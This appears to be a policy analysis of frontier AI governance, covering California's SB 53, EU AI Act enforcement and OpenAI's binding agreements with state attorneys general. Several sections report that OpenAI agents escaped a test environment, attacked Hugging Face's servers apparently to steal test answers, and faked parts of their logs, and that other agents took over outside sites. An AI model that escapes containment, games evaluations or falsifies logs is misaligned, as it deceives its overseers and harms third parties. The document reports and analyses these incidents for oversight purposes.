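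The auditor checks whether the lab complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework, but the act does not require an opinion on the framework's quality. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce, because few financial auditors or AI safety researchers know both fields.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework called for special safeguards to keep such models from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, according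 to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

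The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

To win a penalty, the attorney general would have to prove that the framework required the safeguards and that OpenAI had not applied them. SB 53 excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but not failures to follow a framework. A sincere misreading might therefore reduce the penalty without removing the violation. The act also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. OpenAI's best defense is that it disclosed its interpretation on the day of the release, so nobody was misled. Its weakest point is that it wrote the disputed sentence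 and could easily have changed it beforehand under the law.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Under the older law, the Midas Project could only have accused OpenAI of inconsistency or tried to show that it had misled customers. Under SB 53, it could point to a legal duty, a penalty for breaching it and an official with standing to enforce it, though it still couldn't compel that official to act.

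### A hack that nobody had to report

The Hugging Face breach tested the reporting rules. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a software flaw to escape an internal test and reach the internet. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers, apparently to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Some agents faked parts of their activity logs.

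At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reported. Two of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident require death or injury, and nobody had died or been injured. The fourth, on deception, comes closer to applying because the agents falsified logs. OpenAI could argue that this happened during an evaluation, but the exemption for evaluations covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and this one measured hacking skill. The state would also have had to find a material increase in catastrophic risk. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

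Later that month, in the last days of the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal would require developers to monitor such models for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. In November, Ziosi's report still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

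A lab can break the law in an incident that it does not have to report. Frameworks must cover the risks of internal use, so OpenAI could be liable if, during the test, it did not apply controls that its framework required. A letter to the company on behalf of several states, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), made the related accusation that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated.

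California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the incident in August and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He also said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026)). By then he had not announced a suit for a penalty under SB 53.

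### The legal way to lower a standard

Suppose a lab's framework bars the release of any model that scores above 40 on a test of how much the model helps people make pathogens, unless the lab first adds strong safeguards. A new model scores 55, and the safeguards are not ready.

| What the lab does | Result under SB 53 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model and leaves the framework alone | Failed to follow its framework | $1 million |
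| Does the same and announces that it complied | Also made a false statement | $2 million, if a court counts two violations |
| Raises the limit from 40 to 60, publishes the change and its reasons, then releases | Complied | None |
| Waits for the safeguards | Complied | None |

The public faces the same model in the first three cases. The third lab has to give a reason, and it can't invent one, because a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk is also a violation. An employee who knows the real reason can report it to the attorney general. But "our competitors have released similar models" would be an acceptable justification if it were true.

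Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, when California's SB 53 was already in force. The law required Anthropic to publish the new text and its reasons, but gave the state no say over the change.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said SB 53's minimum requirement is "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* likewise points out that no current American law requires a lab's practices to deal adequately with the risks. SB 53 may even discourage labs from making strong, precise promises, because a lab can break only the promises it makes and can use vague wording as a defense, as OpenAI did in its reply to the Midas Project.

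### A penalty worth minutes of revenue

SB 53 fully covers only labs with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a fully covered lab's revenue. For a lab with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005 percent. By comparison, the 100-megawatt data center in the AEP Ohio example would owe nearly $24 million for leaving its contract early.

For a lab, the penalty matters relative to the cost of delaying a release. If a new model would add 1 percent to the revenue of a company that makes $20 billion a year, each day of delay costs about $550,000. Releasing the model in breach of the framework would then cost less than a two-day delay, even at the maximum penalty for one violation. The $30 million penalty in New York's original bill would have equaled the cost of about 55 days of delay.

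Penalties could add up if a court counted each day or each deployment as a separate violation. A finding that a lab had broken its own safety rules would also hurt its standing with customers, investors and juries, which is probably the stronger deterrent. That deterrent depends on an attorney general bringing a case, and the lawyers and technical experts needed could cost more than the penalty.

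### Whether Washington will displace the state laws

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. On December 11 of that year, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine). According to CSIS, the order also created a task force to sue states and outlined limits on federal funding for those with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt such laws by statute.

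An executive order cannot repeal SB 53. The administration would need an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law. The Next Web reported that Congress was still deadlocked in August. SB 53 gives way to federal law wherever Congress does act. It also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own.

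In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a broader trade that it calls "reverse federalism". Congress would copy the main duties in the three state laws into a federal statute, add evaluations by a federal testing center before release, and then preempt the states. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) warns that labs could be free of the state duties before any federal ones worked. Preemption can take effect on the day a bill becomes law, but the tests, definitions and qualified assessors that the federal system needs could take years to develop. Khan also points out that the federal evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, and that a lab could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline.

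Americans for Responsible Innovation would let Congress override state law only on the specific matters that a strong federal system covers, and would preserve people's existing rights to sue. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, expects a federal law in early 2027, after the new Congress takes office, and wants it to include mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development.

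## The European Union's AI code and binding commitments

California's SB 53 penalizes a lab for breaking its own safety framework but lets the lab decide what the framework contains. The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties directly on the developers of the most capable models, and a lab's framework serves as evidence that it is meeting them. The Act also allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to accept a lab's promise and make it legally binding.

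### A voluntary code for compulsory duties

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses this risk. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

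Article 55 gives little detail on how to do any of this. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on July 10, 2025, provides it. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show by other means that it meets them.

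Signing the code determines which text the European Commission will use to judge a company, but creates no new safety duty. The Commission said it would focus enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code, and asked that someone with authority to bind the company sign the form. Its 2025 guidelines warned that companies that did not sign might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The AI Act also tells the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine.

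About 26 companies were among the first to sign (Kroet, 2025). The Commission now lists 21 that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the other signatories, such as the software company ServiceNow, probably have no model powerful enough for the safety chapter to matter. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it follows the rules on transparency and copyright.

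Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### From a lab's framework to the regulator's file

The safety chapter requires a signatory to write a safety framework, as the Seoul commitments did, but it also specifies what the framework must contain. The framework must cover four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, the lab must define measurable risk tiers and explain why it considers a given level acceptable. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable.

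The lab's security plan must address insider threats, so a lab that excludes "sophisticated insiders", as Anthropic did in May 2025, could have to explain why. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the lab has searched and found no qualified evaluator.

A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework, and of every update, within five business days of confirming it. By the time it releases a model, it must also send the office a report with the test results and its reasons for releasing it. The public may see only a summary, so outsiders can learn less under the European code than under California's law, although the regulator learns more.

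The lab in the earlier example could comply with SB 53 by raising its own pathogen limit from 40 to 60 before releasing a model that scores 55. Under the code, it must send the AI Office its revised framework with a note explaining what changed and why, and the framework must remain at least "state-of-the-art". If the office thinks the new limit is too lax, it can argue that the lab has failed to reduce a systemic risk, even if the revised framework permits the release.

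The code's incident reporting rules are also broader than California's. A lab has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, even if nobody was killed or injured. California officials decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below their reporting threshold, but an attack of that kind clearly meets the code's definition of a reportable incident.

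### Powers that began in August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not penalize a developer that ignored these duties. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. The European Commission explained when it published the code that these powers cover models released since August 2025, while older models have until August 2027 to comply.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What the developer faces |
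|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | To check compliance | A deadline for handing over documents and answers |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Tests by the office or its appointed experts |
| Request measures (Article 93) | If necessary and appropriate; safety fixes require an evaluation that raised serious concern | Corrections, safety fixes, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
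| Fine (Article 101) | For intentional or negligent breaches | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher |

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that evaluations can include access to source code, and ranks the office's powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI. Refusing an information request is itself an offense, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

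The EU could fine a lab with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. If breaking the rules to release a model early added 1 percent to the lab's annual revenue, the maximum European fine would equal three years of that gain. The Commission may fine less, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce, increase or cancel the fine.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, did not delay any of this. Its main changes were later dates for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, according to Gao's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The Commission had also proposed using the Omnibus to concentrate supervision in the AI Office. The office now enforces the Act's transparency rules and prohibitions for AI products whose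 maker also developed the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It therefore oversees both the model and the chatbot of a company like OpenAI.

### Four months of questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report after OpenAI's agents took over a German website (The Star, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*, 2026). Days later, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*,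 2026).

The hardest cases are the Hugging Face attack and a similar episode last summer, in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations during tests. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and made formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In November the AI Office asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

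Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its requests (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Any such case will depend on whether an exemption applies. The Act does not cover research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers quoted by Constantin say the Act therefore does not reach them. The Commission could make two arguments from the text. First, Article 55 requires developers to address risks that stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if the exemption covered everything before release. Second, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world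 conditions. This second argument is weaker, because the Act defines such testing as deliberate testing to gather data, and neither lab meant its agents to get out.

If the lawyers are right, the European rules do not cover the internal use of unreleased models, though a lab's own framework may. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore treats the cases as a test of whether the Act covers escapes.

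### How an offer becomes an order

Under Article 93, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests a measure. If the developer of a systemic-risk model then offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This ends the case on terms the company helped write and places a precise duty on the company without the Commission first having to prove a breach.

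The Commission has not yet used this power on an AI model. It has used a similar one under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends, which they could exchange for vouchers. The Commission opened a case because TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction before the launch, and threatened to suspend the rewards program. TikTok paused the program within days. It offered to withdraw it from the EU permanently and not to launch another program that would get around the withdrawal. The Commission made both promises binding on August 5, 105 days after opening the case.

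A company can avoid a fine by offering commitments, as TikTok did in a later case. The DSA requires large platforms to keep a searchable public archive of their advertisements, and TikTok's was incomplete. In December 2025 the Commission accepted TikTok's commitments to show each ad as users saw it, with the links, and to add new ads within 24 hours. TikTok had between two and twelve months to comply, depending on the commitment. On the day it accepted these commitments, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failures in X's advertising archive.

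Commitments can settle only part of a case. In June 2025 the Commission made promises from the shopping site AliExpress binding, including ones on detecting illegal products and tracing sellers. At the same time, it preliminarily found that AliExpress had underestimated the risk from illegal goods and had failed to penalize repeat offenders properly.

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue for breaking a commitment, even if the Commission never proved the original breach. The AI Act's rules on commitments are less complete.

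| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can offer commitments | Very large platforms and search engines | Developers of systemic-risk models |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide revenue | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Does the fines article name broken commitments? | Yes | No |
| Daily penalties until the company complies | Up to 5% of average daily revenue | None |
| Grounds for reopening a case | Listed, including a broken commitment | None listed |

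The third row could matter in court because Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer that fails to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93". A lab could argue that the Commission never requested a commitment that the lab offered. The Commission could answer that a binding decision would be pointless if nobody could enforce it, or it could instead fine the lab for breaching Article 55. It could avoid the dispute by stating in the decision that a breach of the commitment is also a breach of Article 55.

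The best evidence of what a breach can cost a company comes from EU competition law, which has allowed binding commitments since 2004. In 2009 Microsoft promised to show European users of Windows a screen offering a choice of web browsers. From May 2011 to July 2012 an update left the screen out for about 15 million users, which Microsoft blamed on a technical error. The Commission fined it €561 million, about 1 percent of its yearly revenue. It only had to show that the screen was missing, not that Microsoft had harmed competition. But the Commission relied on Microsoft's own reports of compliance during the lapse, and a skipped safety test would be much harder to notice than a missing browser screen.

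OpenAI may face binding commitments under the DSA before it faces them under the AI Act. According to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so breaking commitments about that service could bring the DSA's maximum fine of 6 percent of turnover. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface notes that the DSA does not regulate how companies build or train models, so a promise about testing would still have to be made binding under the AI Act.

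### Where enforcement could fail

Article 55 requires "adequate" security and the reduction of "possible" risks, and the code lets each lab propose its own risk tiers. A court might hesitate to impose a large fine for breaching such vague terms. The requirement that frameworks be state-of-the-art gives the AI Office a standard for judging a lab. As in negligence law, however, that standard can fall if the labs loosen their frameworks together. Binding commitments are the Act's best remedy for vagueness, because the decision that makes them binding can specify a test, a date and a threshold for one company.

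The office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit's size matters because the Commission must evaluate a model before it can demand safety fixes under Article 93. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarized in Uuk's November newsletter, several AI policy groups warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The office can hire outside experts and has an advisory panel of 60. It also accepts confidential reports from people who work with AI developers, though only the Commission can impose fines.

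Enforcement faces political pressure from the US government, which opposes international regulation, and from European leaders, who fear that strict enforcement would reduce investment. *The New York Times*, summarized by Uuk, found that competitiveness worries had slowed the Act's implementation and that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had not decided whether to toughen regulation. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from her party, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Because the Commission decides whether to open a case and whether to accept weak commitments to close one, a lab backed by a friendly government could hope for generous terms.

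Meta and DeepSeek have not signed the code, but they owe the same Article 55 duties as OpenAI, a signatory, for any systemic-risk model they release in the EU. They are harder for the AI Office to assess because it cannot hold them to the code's deadlines for sending frameworks and model reports. Open-weight models are a more serious problem because the Commission can order a developer to withdraw one from the European market but cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

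## OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general

In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California made a promise by OpenAI binding without relying on an AI law. OpenAI agreed to keep a committee that can stop it from releasing a model. The attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI began as a charity and wanted to restructure. The European Commission has not yet made a frontier lab's promise binding.

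### Why OpenAI needed the states' consent

OpenAI has been a Delaware nonprofit corporation since 2015. According to *An Open Letter* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, the nonprofit's charitable purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work, "benefits all of humanity" rather than to advance anyone's private gain.

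A charity has no owners who can sue if its directors misuse its assets, and its beneficiaries are usually too scattered to act. State law therefore makes the attorney general responsible for acting against such misuse. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they incorporated elsewhere.

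Either attorney general could have asked a court to block OpenAI's restructuring, and investors would have been reluctant to buy shares while a judge might still undo it. OpenAI therefore wanted both to agree not to object, though it did not need formal approval of the kind a commission gives a special contract.

States have usually used this leverage to get money. When Blue Cross of California became a for-profit insurer in the 1990s, regulators had it endow two health foundations with about $3 billion. With OpenAI, the attorneys general also negotiated over who would control the company.

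### A profit cap that OpenAI could remove

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Profits above the caps belonged to OpenAI's nonprofit parent.

The October 2025 restructuring removed the caps. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Microsoft holds 27 percent, according to Fortune (2026).

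Whether the public lost money depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) puts the nonprofit's earlier stake at about 2 percent, based on press reports, and notes that OpenAI never disclosed the full terms of the caps on investors' returns. Suppose investors would have reached their caps once OpenAI had paid out $5 trillion in total.

| Total eventually paid out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share now, before the warrant |
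|---|---|---|
| $4 trillion | $80 billion | $1.04 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $5.1 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit is much better off now unless OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable, which is the outcome the caps were for.

The nonprofit and the investors could agree to remove the caps, just as the two signatories to a utility contract can weaken it without asking households. The public had no right to object except through an attorney general. The two attorneys general did not insist on keeping the caps, but they examined whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price. Delaware hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to help.

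### How the nonprofit kept control

OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have given up much more nonprofit control. The new company would "run and control" the business, while a separate nonprofit funded work in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October 2024. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations sent California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), arguing that OpenAI was letting private investors profit from charitable assets.

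On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its plans. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes OpenAI's change of plan to pressure from both attorneys general.

### What OpenAI signed

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement dated October 27, commits OpenAI to a long list of terms. In it, Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to the company's restructuring. A San Francisco court decides any disputes. The agreement has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent.

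The next day Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, on the condition that OpenAI make nearly the same commitments. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, both attorneys general agreed not to object as long as OpenAI met the conditions, and both reserved the right to go to court.

The two attorneys general had also written to OpenAI's board in September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT. They wrote that safe deployment "will be required and enforced by our respective offices" (quoted in MLex, 2025). The letter set out what the officials expected, and OpenAI did not sign it. The closest signed term is a promise to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which OpenAI would clearly break only if it stopped taking such measures.

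| Term | Who can enforce it | How long it lasts | Can OpenAI change it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors | Both attorneys general, and the nonprofit under the company's charter | While the nonprofit holds its special Class N shares | Yes, if the nonprofit's board gives up those shares |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Both attorneys general, and the nonprofit as a shareholder | No end date | No |
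| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release | Both attorneys general, and the nonprofit under a separate contract | No end date | It can change the committee's authority after notifying California |
| The committee's chair stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings | Both attorneys general | No end date | No |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | Both attorneys general | Due within one year | No |
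| The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | Both attorneys general | No end date | No |
| The company reports publicly each year, and its leaders meet the attorneys general regularly | Both attorneys general | No end date | No, but it writes the report |
| Headquarters stay in California | California | No end date | Yes, if the directors' legal duties require a move |

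The California agreement sets no penalty for breaking any of these terms, so the remedy is whatever a court orders. A judge could make OpenAI appoint a missing director or publish a late report. Charity law also lets an attorney general sue nonprofit directors who neglect their duties, and in serious cases a court can remove them. But because the agreement has no equivalent of AEP Ohio's exit fee, OpenAI might pay very little if it broke a term and complied once sued.

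Only the nonprofit is a party to the California agreement, although many of the terms describe what OpenAI Group will do. California can hold the nonprofit to its duty to control the company, but it might have trouble suing the company itself for breaking the agreement.

The nonprofit's board can also give up control. Before agreeing to a change of control, it must give 21 days' notice, and California may hire consultants at the nonprofit's expense to study the plan. Bonta would then have to sue to stop the change. In Texas, by contrast, Sempra could not buy its share of Oncor until the state commission approved the deal.

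The agreement protects the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation but does not cover how OpenAI describes it elsewhere. *Fortune* found that the organization had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years and removed every reference to safety from the latest version.

### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. Under the agreements, it can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or stop its release, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee could therefore still refuse a release after OpenAI had loosened its framework to permit it, which closes a gap in SB 53.

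This power became more important in May 2026, when OpenAI published a second safety document to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new document omits the framework's promise to stop developing a model that reaches a "critical" level of capability. If SB 53 penalties apply only to the new document, the committee may be the main check on whether OpenAI keeps the framework's stricter promises.

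Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to two models and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody at the company had resisted. His testimony is good evidence that the committee uses its power, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a delay threatened a major product, because OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved or why.

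OpenAI has also kept private the board resolution that defines the committee's authority and the contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety actions. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

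### Directors who oversee themselves

As of September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The nonprofit can dismiss the company's directors, but most of the people who would make that decision are those directors themselves. They must take yearly training on their two sets of duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

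Most of the company's directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten nonprofit directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are OpenAI customers. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and had not done so as of September.

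Shareholders can also dismiss the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Shareholders other than the nonprofit held 74 percent of the company after the restructuring. If every share has one vote, about nine-tenths of those shares would be needed to remove a director against the nonprofit's wishes, so the other shareholders could not do it without Microsoft. The nonprofit would then choose the replacement. These rules protect the board well against outside investors, but they do not help if the directors put the business first.

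### What the agent attack tested

The committee's authority covers model "development and deployment", so the agreements clearly apply to the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies to those tests.

On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to one of its evaluations, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the flaw and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed, and OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible.

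Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions. A breach would be hard to prove because the duty applies to directors, and staff made the known decisions. An attorney general would need to show that the directors knew about the earlier warnings or failed to make sure someone told them. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation, but not whether the committee knew of the problems before the attack.

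In October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported that a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was also likely to escalate. On November 16, Bonta announced a lawsuit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

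The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control, but "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Its title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta could sue under either law even if OpenAI had never been a charity or signed an agreement. The unfair competition law also sets a penalty for each violation, which the agreement does not.

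The lawsuit also raises doubts about the oversight terms. OpenAI had promised Bonta's office regular meetings and "timely information about its operations". According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI withheld the full list of incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". If that is true, the meetings did not give the state the information it needed, and the state had to rely on subpoenas, which it could have served on any lab.

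### Musk's failed lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit origins. In May 2026 a jury rejected his $150 billion claim, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026).

Donors generally cannot sue over how a charity uses a completed gift unless they reserved that right when they gave it. Musk's case reached trial, but he won no right to enforce the founding promises. The two attorneys general are therefore the only parties with well-established authority to enforce them.

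The trial nevertheless helped the public oversee OpenAI, because it produced both the testimony about the committee's two delays and Taylor's description of the nonprofit. The agreements require a yearly public report on the company's progress toward its mission, but OpenAI had not yet published the first when Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance in September.

### Selling shares to the public

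In August 2026 OpenAI's finance chief told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. In a letter published by the Economic Security Project, a coalition asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to act before OpenAI goes public. The coalition wants an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the Foundation's governance provides independent oversight of them.

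OpenAI's share sales do not by themselves reduce the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, because that power comes from its Class N shares, not the size of its stake. They can shrink the stake, however, and if all of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March bought new shares, the nonprofit's holding fell from 26 to about 22 percent. A listing that did not change the Class N rights might not trigger the 21-day notice.

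A listing would put more pressure on the directors, since a safety delay could immediately lower the share price. The warrant also gives the nonprofit a financial interest in a higher share price. If the number of shares stayed the same, the warrant would pay out once the company was worth about $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this interest could bias the committee toward releasing models sooner.

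### Too weak, or the strongest hold on any lab

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about the two delays now provides some evidence, but only on safety. Outside safety and security, the company's directors are allowed to weigh profit as directors of other public benefit corporations do. Not For Private Gain objects that the mission does not also come first in decisions such as lobbying.

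The term on the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, is also weak. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. According to Delaware's summary of the commitments, the company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. But the California text only requires the company to publish the Charter, and the company's certificate of incorporation does not include the promise to stop competing.

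Supporters of the agreement emphasize that it keeps the nonprofit in control. In *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), the Office of Senator Chris Coons called it a "landmark deal" that also gives the company room to compete. Even Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the campaign against the restructuring, saw "silver linings" in the directors' safety duty and the committee's power to halt releases, according to Obsolete.

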